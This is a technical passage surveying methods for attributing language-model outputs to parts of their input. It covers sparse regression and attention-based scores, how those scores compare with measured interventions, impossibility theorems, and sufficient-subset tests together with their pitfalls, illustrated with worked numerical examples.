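ContextCite, the sparse regression described earlier, starts from interventions. In each run it removes each source, usually a sentence, with probability ½, independently of the others. It then converts the probability p of the original statement to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear formula better than p does. After the last run it fits the formula

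b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

In the earlier example with 98 sentences, the two main sentences received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next received 3.06. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the effect of removing both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear formula was appropriate there.

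Even a score fitted to removals measures something different from the effect of removing one source from the full text. On average, half the sources are missing in each run. With enough runs and no penalty, wᵢ is the average change from adding source i, taken over all combinations of the other sources. If we fit a linear formula to the four versions of the film prompt, each adjective gets a weight of ½, although removing either one from the full prompt changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest keeping a few removals out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts the results of those removals. This tests the first premise on the prompt being studied.

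"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" compares its method with simpler scores on question answering and news summaries. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. Another checked whether summed scores correctly ranked random removals by their effect on log-probability. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives with only 32 runs of the model. This is partly expected, because its scores are fitted to the effects of removing sentences, which is also the edit the tests use. The result for average attention is more informative because it suggests that a score can be a decent guide for one model but not for another. Average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

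That finding led to AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It keeps the attention heads separate and learns how far to trust each one:

score of source s = sum over all heads h of θ_h · Attn_h(s)

Here Attn_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of many training texts and fitted the θ_h to the measured effects. Scoring a new text then needs no removals, so the score is a prediction of the effect, not a measurement. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about a kicker's field goals. One head gives high weight to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer, while two others give high weight to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many removals for each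 text, with a fraction of the computation. Attention therefore contains information about effects, but the researchers needed measured effects to learn which heads carry it.

### How the predictions compare with interventions

Jin and colleagues tested whether attribution scores predict measured effects on 576 prompts that they had not used to develop their method, with four models of up to 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts asked for a letter from a list of invented records, and 128 asked for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt, they scored 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. For the invented records, they measured how far the answer's logit moved relative to the logit of a letter that was not a value in any record. For the Wikipedia questions, they used the answer's log-probability. They then computed the rank correlation between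 scores and effects, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

RIFT's scores had average correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects, depending on the model and type of prompt. Rollout, attention flow and a token's distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. On the invented records, gradient × input reached 0.18 to 0.33. In 383 of the 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, so its scores in those models reflected only a token's position. The measured effects were almost unrelated to position.

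Even the measured effects are noisy. The effects of two random replacements of the same token had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, and RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 77% to 96% of that. RIFT mainly separates tokens that hold the answer from tokens that don't. On the invented records, a rule that only marked the relevant records would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. These figures also ignore the direction of each effect. With direction included, RIFT's correlation was 0.29 to 0.47, so it is better at finding the tokens an answer is sensitive to than at telling whether they favor that answer. All the answers were single tokens, and no prompt was longer than 307 tokens.

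Gradient scores looked better in the test of Jacobian Scopes. Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. For the smallest Llama model, on passages whose last word depends on clues many sentences earlier, the average drop was 0.26 for random tokens, 1.28 for gradient × input and 1.32 for Fisher Scope. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Jacobian Scope beat the best older gradient method by a statistically significant margin. All the gradient methods produced much larger drops than random tokens, though the differences among them were often tiny.

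The two results for gradient × input are compatible. One test set embeddings to zero, which is the edit whose effect this score approximates, whereas Jin and colleagues replaced the token with another word. It is also easier to place a few influential tokens in the top-scoring fifth of a passage than to rank twelve tokens correctly. Passing one test is therefore only limited evidence that a score would pass the other.

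Pramanik and colleagues checked scores against an intervention inside the network. HETA multiplies a score similar to rollout by the sum of two terms. One is based on second derivatives, and the other on how the model's prediction changes when one masks the token. For 2,000 examples they took the tokens that each method ranked highest, replaced what those tokens contribute to the internal state at the answer position with values from a reference run, and measured the drop in log-probability. On the model GPT-J they found:

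| Score | Rank correlation with the effect | Top-ten tokens with almost no effect |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 12% |
| Ranking based only on interventions | 0.62 | 21% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 30% |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 35% |

"Almost no effect" means a drop of less than 0.01, so about a third of the tokens in a gradient-based top ten made practically no difference. The results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters were similar. HETA's lead can't be credited entirely to prediction, because its score already includes the result of masking each token. The ranking that scored 0.62 came from interventions, yet it agreed only moderately with the intervention in the test, which suggests that the choice of intervention changes which tokens look important.

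### Why no score comes with a guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods can't close the remaining gap between scores and measured effects for every model. The theorems cover methods that are complete, in the sense given above, and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave quite differently near the input, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

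If a model has one numerical input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, then f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. Similarly, each of the two canceling negations in the door prompt has a Shapley value of 0, although removing either one reverses the answer.

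These worst-case results don't show how often trained language models behave this way. They also don't cover single-removal effects, raw gradients or attention weights, none of which is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out, which for tokens means editing the prompt.

### Few high scores and few large effects

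The best evidence that outputs depend on few parts of a text comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who counted relevant sentences, meaning those whose removal changes a statement's probability at least twofold. They used responses that Llama-3-8B wrote for 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. In news summaries, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences, and the stories averaged 32 sentences. In answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, 95% of statements had at most 6, and the articles averaged 103 sentences. These counts come from measured effects, not from a sparse fit. They also explain why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences, since the number of runs a sparse fit needs grows mainly with the number of sources that matter.

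The evidence is weaker for tokens. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words, the fitted formula predicted the effects of removals less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear formula to capture. The twofold threshold also excludes small effects. In the prompt about Maria Lind, "Bergen" and "lives" would count as relevant, but "live", with a drop of 0.41, would not.

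Small effects can add up to more than the large ones. Suppose that effects simply add, and that 2 tokens each have an effect of 1.0 on the log-probability of a model's answer, while 40 others each have an effect of 0.1. The 2 large effects total 2.0, and the 40 small ones total 4.0. With many independent removals, the penalty in a sparse fit reduces every weight by a fixed amount and sets weights below that amount to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the fit gives the first 2 tokens weights of 0.8 each and the other 40 weights of zero.

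| | 2 strong tokens | 40 weak tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score of each in the sparse fit | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share of the total score | 100% | 0% |
| Effect of removing the whole group | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Probability of the answer without the group | 0.12 | 0.016 |

The scores correctly identify which single tokens matter most. Only two tokens have nonzero scores, but the forty tokens that score zero together have twice the effect. This example doesn't depend on redundancy or interaction between tokens. A list of top scores therefore can't show that the rest of the prompt made little difference. Testing that requires removing the rest as a group.

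### Scores borrowed from another model

Gradients and attention weights are available only to people with access to the model's internals. Companies that offer models over the internet usually release at most the log-probabilities of a few tokens, and some release none. One workaround is to compute scores on an open model and assume that they hold for the closed one. Small stand-in models can also reduce computation. AttriBoT, a 2025 method for estimating the effect of removing each part of a long text, uses them as one of several shortcuts.

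In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the effects of removing text agree between models, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They removed sentences one at a time from 3,270 prompts that each ask a yes-or-no question about a passage, and recorded the change in each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation between the two sets of effects, which is 1 for perfect agreement up to scale. The median was 0.451 for removing sentences and 0.168 for removing single words. For sentences, shuffling the effects would give about 0.175, and comparing repeated measurements would give at least 0.913.

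The models agreed more on their predictions, with a median of 0.718, than on removal effects. Much of that gap arises because models that mostly answer correctly will agree on which questions to answer yes. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for removal effects, and among those whose correct answer is no, it was 0.407 and 0.429. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models give the same answers for different reasons. Agreement on effects was low in both groups, but that doesn't mean either model's effects are wrong, since two models can depend on different sentences.

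Attention showed the opposite pattern. Average attention agreed closely between open models, with a median of 0.904, but attention in one model barely predicted removal effects in the others, with a median of 0.002. This test is harder than the one Jin and colleagues used, because it pools all parts of all prompts, including instructions, and compares attention in one model with effects in another. It still shows that the same attention pattern in two models is no evidence that the same words drive their answers.

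One model's scores predict effects on another model better for some prompts than for others. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, this method was right 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. In the other two thirds of prompts, Qwen's guess was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the prompts on which the open model was most confident did not improve the success rate for any of the twelve model pairs they tested.

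## What a sufficient subset proves

Testing whether a subset is sufficient means intervening on the tokens outside it. If the model keeps its answer, the test shows only that replacing all of those tokens together, in one particular way, doesn't change the answer. The test can't show what would happen without the subset, which stays in place throughout. The second premise makes the stronger claim that the subset contains what the model used on the full text.

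### Backward selection step by step

Carter and colleagues use a number f(x), such as the probability that a classifier gives to a class, and a threshold τ. The model reaches its decision if f(x) ≥ τ. A subset of the input tokens is sufficient if f still reaches τ when a mask replaces every token outside the subset.

Take the review "A dull, tedious film, and not funny". Let f be the probability that the review is negative, and let τ be 0.80. Suppose that only "dull", "tedious", "not" and "funny" affect f, which is 0.98 for the full text and 0.50 with all four masked. The algorithm first tries masking each word on its own. f is 0.94 without "dull", 0.96 without "tedious", 0.75 without "not" and 0.97 without "funny", so the algorithm masks "funny", because that lowers f least. It then repeats this with the remaining three words, and so on until none are left.

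Next, the algorithm restores words in the reverse order of their removal until f reaches 0.80. "Dull" was removed last and gives 0.85 by itself, so {dull} is the first subset. The algorithm then masks "dull" permanently and starts again with the other words.

| Round | f at the start | f after masking each word | Subset found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | funny 0.97, not 0.95, tedious 0.85, dull 0.50 | {dull}, with f = 0.85 |
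| 2 | 0.94 | funny 0.84, not 0.82, tedious 0.50 | {tedious}, with f = 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.83 | funny 0.60, not 0.50 | {not, funny}, with f = 0.83 |

After round 3, f is 0.50 and the search ends. The aim is a collection of subsets that meets three criteria:

1. Each subset alone reaches the threshold.
2. No smaller part of any subset reaches it.
3. The rest of the input, with all the subsets masked, does not reach it.

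Carter and colleagues prove that masking the whole collection always changes the decision, as the third criterion requires. For the second criterion, they prove the weaker result that dropping any one token from a subset takes f below τ, and that the search found no smaller sufficient set on its way to that subset.

The door prompt from earlier, "The door is never not locked. Is it locked now?", shows how this guarantee differs from the criterion. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 with the first "locked" masked, and 0.10 with either negation masked. The algorithm masks "locked" first, because that lowers the probability least, and then the two negations. Restoring either negation, or both, doesn't bring the probability up to 0.80, so the algorithm restores all three words and reports {never, not, locked}. Dropping any one of them changes the answer, but "locked"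 alone would have been enough, and the algorithm never tested it.

The algorithm reports no subset if f reaches the threshold with every token masked. A model that outputs "Yes" for almost any input therefore has no sufficient subset in this sense, and Carter and colleagues argue that it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for such a default decision.

### Several subsets can suffice

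In the film review, {dull} came first only because it scored 0.85 and {tedious} scored 0.82. Carter and colleagues found the same pattern in a real beer review. They had trained an older type of neural network to predict how reviewers rated a beer's aroma, and it predicted a high rating for a long, enthusiastic review of a barleywine. Their algorithm found three subsets in that review with no token in common, each enough for the same prediction. Someone who stopped after the first would have had a correct list of sufficient words but wouldn't have known about the other two.

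Even three is a low count, because masking each subset before looking for the next rules out subsets that overlap. Carter and colleagues did this on purpose, to keep the list short enough to read. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, without that restriction, a single input with n features can have "n choose n/2" minimal sufficient subsets, all of the smallest possible size. For example, if a model labels a review negative whenever at least 15 of its 30 words are critical, and all 30 are, then any 15 words suffice and no 14 do, which makes 155,117,520 subsets. Trained models are unlikely to be so symmetric, but a document that states the same fact in many places comes closer to this than the Lind prompt does.

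A sufficient subset also shows only what is enough for one model, not where the evidence in a text lies. Carter and colleagues trained a second network of a different design on the same beer reviews. The two networks performed similarly, but the subsets that sufficed for one typically did not suffice for the other. When the researchers kept only the sentences that annotators had marked as describing the aroma, the first network often failed to reach its original decision.

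The tokens with the highest attribution scores often don't form a sufficient subset either. Carter and colleagues took the top tokens under several scoring methods, including integrated gradients, and kept as many as their own subset contained. The model's output on these tokens alone often fell far below the threshold. When they added more top-scoring tokens until the selections passed, the selections became much larger than the subsets from backward selection. As in the earlier comparison with Shapley values, the method that searched for sufficiency was bound to do well. Still, a list of tokens can evidently satisfy the first premise reasonably well and fail the test behind the second.

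### Building a subset up from nothing

Backward selection on p tokens takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model to find the first subset, which is 465 runs for a prompt of 30 tokens and 500,500 for one of 1,000. Explaining a whole output means repeating the search for every token the model wrote. Greedy rationalization, a search designed for language models, instead starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds whichever token most raises the probability of the word the model predicted. It stops as soon as that word is the model's top choice. If 5 tokens out of 1,000 are enough, this takes 4,990 runs.

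In the prompt about Maria Lind, the search would probably add "Bergen" first. Suppose the model then gives "Norway" a probability of 0.60 and "Bergen" 0.30. The search next adds "live" and stops if this raises the probability of "Bergen" to 0.62. The search can do badly when tokens matter only in combination, which is one reason Carter and colleagues preferred to work backward. In the question about Ana's apples, neither "three" nor "four" alone brings the answer "Seven" much closer, so the search is not much more likely to pick either number than an irrelevant word.

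There is a more basic difficulty. A language model learns from whole texts, and nothing in that training settles what it should predict from a few scattered words. For the search to be informative, predictions from different subsets have to fit together, as if they all came from one probability distribution over complete texts. If one token u is missing from the context and S is what remains, this means

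p(y | S) = Σ p(u | S) · p(y | S, u)

where the sum runs over every token that could fill the gap. A prediction made with a gap is then an average of the predictions made with the gap filled. In the Lind prompt, "Bergen" had a probability of 0.90 with "lives" in place and 0.15 with "studied". If those were the only two candidates, the prediction with a gap would have to lie between 0.15 and 0.90. The value of 0.45 that we got by deleting "lives" qualifies, and would follow if the model gave "lives" a 40% chance of filling the gap. A value of 0.95 could not come from any such average.

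Briefly training a model further on incomplete text can bring it closer to this condition, but the subsets then describe the retrained model, which is slightly different from the one that wrote the output. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) also argue in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that hiding words arbitrarily during training may hide critical ones and make the model worse at its task, because it is unclear which words to hide and how many.

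### How much text a prediction needs

Small sufficient subsets are common in ordinary text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the most recent tokens a model needs to predict the next one, using passages from news stories, government reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and other documents. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the last 32 tokens, then gradually more, until the top prediction was the actual next token and its probability exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.2. For passages of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases.

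The figure covers only predictions that were correct and confident given the full passage, so it excludes cases where the models struggled. It is also an upper limit, because the search tried only unbroken runs of at least 32 tokens, and a freely chosen subset could be much smaller. But the next word in running text is often easy to guess from the current sentence, unlike the answer to a question about a document. Vakilian and colleagues also tested short answers to questions about stories, excluding questions that a model could answer without the story. For over half of the answer tokens, the probability rose by at least 0.05 when Llama-3-8B could see the full text instead of only the last 32 tokens. Fewer than 5% of other tokens gained that much.

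This evidence has mixed implications for the second premise. It makes it plausible that a model often needs little of its input. But if most confident predictions have a short sufficient subset, finding one for a particular output is unsurprising and gives little evidence of whether the model used those tokens rather than others.

Most of these tests count the output as preserved if the top answer stays the same, which is less than preserving the model's probabilities. Let P be the distribution over next tokens given the full text, Q the distribution given the subset, and M their average. Vakilian and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance,

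JSD = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(t) · log(P(t)/M(t)) over all tokens t. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms and only three possible answers, the Lind prompt might give:

| Tokens kept | Bergen | Oslo | Norway | Distance from full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| lives, Bergen, live | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
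| Bergen, live | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Both subsets preserve the top answer, but the model gives it a much lower probability with only two tokens. When Vakilian and colleagues required a distance of at most 0.2, short contexts were still the most common, though less so than before. With a limit of 0.1, the lengths varied more, and in some settings most passages needed either very little text or nearly all of it. This split was weaker in the long documents. Someone who samples answers from the model, or who wants to know why it gave an answer 90% probability, therefore needs a larger subset than someone who only wants the same top word.

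### Masks, random words and any words at all

So far a mask has stood in for the missing tokens. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by what replaces them:

- A subset has baseline sufficiency if the model makes the same prediction when one fixed filler, such as a mask, replaces everything else.
- It has probabilistic sufficiency if the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when one draws the other tokens at random from a stated distribution.
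- It has robust sufficiency if the prediction stays the same for every allowed choice of the other tokens.

In the film review, {dull} has baseline sufficiency, since f is 0.85 with the rest masked. It may well have probabilistic sufficiency too. If the review stays negative 93% of the time when the other positions are filled with random words, it passes for δ = 0.1. But it isn't robust if those positions can hold any words, because "Never dull, always gripping, and very funny" is a positive review with "dull" in the same position. Hardly any short subset of a prompt could pass that test with a language model, since the other positions could hold a negation or an instruction to answer something else.

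Robust sufficiency comes closest to the everyday meaning of "these words were enough". In practice, people restrict which replacements count, which can make the robust test easier to pass than the baseline test. Bassan and colleagues tested subsets of pixels that Carter and colleagues' algorithm had picked from images of handwritten digits. When an attack searched for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the prediction, the prediction stayed the same in 98% of images. When they set those pixels to zero, it stayed the same in only 46%. The zeros lay far outside the range of changes that the attack could make, so passing the robust test did not guarantee passing the baseline test. For such cases, *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) sensibly proposes attaching to every sufficient set a list of the variables that one assumes nobody will change.

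Guaranteeing that the prediction never changes also takes many more features. In tests on 50 digit images, *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found that allowing even a slight chance of a different prediction made the subsets much simpler.

For text, Bassan and colleagues compared methods on film reviews, using classifiers built on the language model BERT. An earlier method, Anchors, looks for words that preserve a prediction when the other words are randomly changed. Their own method, sufficient subset training, trains a classifier to output a score for each token along with its prediction. The tokens that score above a cutoff form the subset. During training, the classifier runs a second time with filler in place of every token outside the subset, and it is penalized for a changed prediction and for a large subset.

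| Method | Share of review kept | Same prediction with masks | Same prediction with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Backward selection | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Subset training with masks | 29.0% | 98.1% | – |
| Subset training with random words | 49.7% | – | 95.7% |

Subsets from Anchors and backward selection preserved the prediction equally often when random words replaced the rest of the text, but masks changed the prediction for most of the Anchors subsets. Whether a subset counted as sufficient therefore depended on the filler. Subset training had to keep more text to preserve the prediction with random words than with masks, probably because random words can push a review toward the other class, while masks are neutral. On a second task, judging how two sentences relate logically, Anchors and backward selection preserved the prediction less than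 half the time with either filler. Subset training preserved it 95–96% of the time but kept 39–54% of the text. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both tasks, but it can't explain a model already trained without it.

### The cost of an exact answer

Checking a subset against one filler takes a single run of the model, while checking it against random fillers takes a sample of runs. If 100 random fillings all preserve the answer, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of fillings would change it. Testing robust sufficiency directly over all words is infeasible, because 27 free positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give about 7 × 10¹²⁶ combinations.

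Finding the smallest sufficient subset is even harder, because it also requires searching among the subsets. Bassan and colleagues prove that for a common type of neural network, this problem is NP-complete when the filler is fixed. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the input, unless P = NP. For probabilistic and robust sufficiency, they place the problem in classes that most computer scientists believe are harder.

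Accepting a subset that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. With a fixed or random filler, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Returning the whole input is always within a factor of n, so no fast method can guarantee much better than that unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they don't directly limit how fast heuristic methods run. Still, Anchors hit a ten-minute limit on 20% of the film reviews. A "minimal" subset of a long prompt is usually one from which no single token can be removed, as in Carter and colleagues' guarantee, and not necessarily the smallest possible.

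### Sufficient compared with which other inputs?

The choice of filler determines which other inputs we compare with the original. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes this explicit by defining sufficiency relative to a stated distribution of inputs. If the explanation for labeling a picture "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, the explanation's sufficiency is the share of pictures with a zebra in that distribution that get the same label.

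Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend the idea to explanations of any form, including written ones. Let e be the explanation of an input x, and let q(x′ | e) describe how likely each other input x′ is among those that share that explanation. The explanation is sufficient if

p(y | x) = Σ q(x′ | e) · p(y | x′)

for every output y, where the sum runs over all inputs x′. In words, averaging the model's output over the inputs that share the explanation gives back its output on the original. For a subset of tokens, these are the inputs that have the same tokens in the same places. A fixed mask is the special case where q puts all its weight on one input.

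Their theorem requires only that the model's output vary among inputs that share the explanation. The same explanation can then be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for texts that call a film dull and 0.05 for texts that say it is never dull. If q contains only texts of the first kind, the average for "dull" is 0.95, the same as for the original review, so the word is sufficient. In a collection of thriller reviews, half of the texts might say "never a dull moment". The average is then 0.50, and the word is insufficient, although the model and the original review have not changed. The condition fails only when every input that shares the explanation gets the same output, and such a subset has robust sufficiency over all those inputs.

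Once the distribution is fixed, whether a set of tokens suffices is still a fact about the model. But the claim "these tokens suffice" is incomplete without the distribution, and someone who picks the distribution after seeing the results could often get whichever answer they wanted.

Written explanations have no natural filler, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model supply one. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives only the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it. It answers those too, and the researchers compare the new distribution of outputs with the original. They call this a favorable setting because the model being tested writes the alternative inputs. The explanations were still generally insufficient, and bigger or more accurate models did not do much better. The alternative inputs may be partly responsible, because a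 model can explain its answer well and still write poor examples from the explanation. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) avoids that step by having models name their top three factors from a fixed list, then testing the factors with controlled changes to the input. The researchers then check whether the model's ranking agrees with the measured necessity and sufficiency of the factors, and whether any factor the model left out scores higher than the lowest-scoring one it named.

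## How a sufficient subset can mislead

A subset can be sufficient and still contain little of what the model used on the full text. Three problems can cause this, and each needs a different check. The model may respond differently to a fragment than to a whole prompt, it may give the same answer to almost any input, or the choice of tokens may itself reveal the answer.

### Confident answers to fragments

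*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration, though it predates today's large language models. It uses a procedure called input reduction, which estimates from the gradient how much the model's confidence would fall without each word, deletes the word that matters least, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find shorter inputs, the procedure also follows several alternative deletions at each step.

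"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" gives an example that uses a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. John Jacob Astor IV gave him $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction left the passage unchanged and cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

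The average reduced question in this dataset, SQuAD, had 2.27 words. People answered these questions much less accurately than the model did. They scored 80.58 with the original questions and 31.72 with the reduced ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Feng and colleagues also showed people each reduced question next to one of the same length made by deleting words at random. People preferred the reduced question only 53.70% of the time.

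Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) blanked out 95% of the pixels in small photographs, after which people could no longer recognize the objects. The classifiers were as accurate on the remaining pixels as on the full photographs, and slightly more confident.

These results have two possible explanations. The model may rely on odd cues even when given the full text, in which case "did" is a correct explanation of a bad model. Or it may process full questions sensibly but behave erratically on fragments, in which case "did" provides no information about the original answer.

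Some of the evidence suggests that models do rely on odd cues. Feng and colleagues also reduced sentences in a task where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave 150 reduced sentences to another model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to carry over so often. They also note that earlier researchers had trained models to do this task from the second sentence alone, so its wording evidently carries information about the label. The image results are less clear. One network classified images with 94.8% accuracy from the 5% of pixels selected for it, but a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting values, reached only 25.8% on those pixels.

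Other evidence suggests that models treat fragments differently from full inputs. Feng and colleagues trained their models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced question then grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the question about Tesla became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People also did better with the new reduced questions, scoring 51.61. The training therefore changed the sufficient subsets a lot but hardly changed the model's accuracy on full questions, which went from 77.41 to 78.03. It may also have changed which words the model relied on in full questions, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

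A model's behavior on full texts doesn't determine its behavior on fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with a deliberately rigged model, which nobody would build for ordinary use. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input was a full text, the tenth of its words that an attribution method had selected, or the words left over. They passed full texts to the original classifier, but gave the predicted label full confidence for selected words and zero confidence for leftovers. On yes-or-no questions about passages, they scored sufficiency as the confidence on the selected words minus the confidence on the full text. This score rose from −0.06 to 0.12 even for words selected at random, while the answers to full texts were as accurate as before.

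We need to go back to the full text to find out which reading is correct for a particular answer. Another example from Feng and colleagues is suited to this. The passage says that before the Super Bowl the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, and the model still answered "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9, although the remaining words didn't show which team the question was about.

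One can check this by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it doesn't use the team's name in ordinary questions either, and input reduction has exposed a real fault. If it switches to San Jose State, the model does use the name, and its confident answer without it only shows how it handles a broken question. To check any other subset, one changes a word outside it so that the prompt still reads naturally but has a different correct answer, then sees whether the model's answer changes.

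More recent models also handle prompts that barely read as language. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) used a small separate model to score the tokens of a prompt, deleted the low-scoring ones, and gave the remainder to larger models. In their example, a short film review becomes "movie good liked much". When they instead deleted the highest-scoring fifth of tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini still classified a text's sentiment correctly 91% of the time.

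When a model gives the same answer to a nonsensical fragment as to the full input, that is not always a sign of a fault. A person could tell that "movie good liked much" is praise, but couldn't answer a question that consists only of the word "did". It is worrying when the fragment gives a careful reader no basis for the answer.

### Default answers

Suppose a prompt contains an article about Paris followed by the question "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" The model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.97. If we blank out the whole article and leave only the question, the probability is still 0.95. Almost any handful of words from the article will count as a sufficient subset, because the model had already learned the answer in training.

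The check takes one extra run of the model, with every token under study removed. In the notation used for Shapley values, with the log-probability of the answer as the output v, the share of the effect that a subset S accounts for is

share = [v(S) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

For the Paris article, the denominator is log 0.97 − log 0.95 = 0.02. The whole article barely changed the answer's probability, so there is almost no effect for a subset of it to explain. For the prompt about Maria Lind, suppose that "Bergen" has a probability of 0.01 when everything except the question is blanked out, 0.88 when only "lives" and "Bergen" are restored, and 0.90 on the full prompt. The denominator is then 4.50 and the numerator is 4.48, so the two words account for over 99% of the effect. This rules out a default answer, but it doesn't prove that the model used those words on the full prompt.

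A model's default answer can affect the sufficient subsets for some labels and not others. If a model labels an empty review "negative" with high confidence, every review it labels negative has a sufficient subset with no words in it, and any neutral words would probably be sufficient too. A sufficient subset for a positive label still needs words that push the model away from its default. The negative subsets contain no evidence, but someone who compares them with the positive ones might conclude that the model needs less evidence to label a review negative.

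A default answer may also come from a part of the prompt that the search left unchanged. Feng and colleagues cut the question about Tesla but kept the passage, and a passage that short offers few plausible answers. One way to test whether "did" mattered is to give the model the same passage with no question. If the model gives the same answer, the passage was enough and "did" contributed nothing. The answer to the Broncos question does not look like a pure default, because the model was about 0.9 confident when the question was down to "Where did practice Super?", but its confidence fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 once "Where" was removed.

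FRUGALPROMPT shows how much this problem varies from task to task. Raiyan and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tokens, a random selection, or the lowest-scoring tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers when they kept half of the tokens, as scored by one of their two methods. The sentiment and math results are from o3-mini, and the commonsense results are from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

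| Tokens kept | Sentiment | Commonsense questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| highest-scoring half | 93% | 83% | 33% |
| random half | 89% | 71% | 6% |
| lowest-scoring half | 63% | 63% | 1% |

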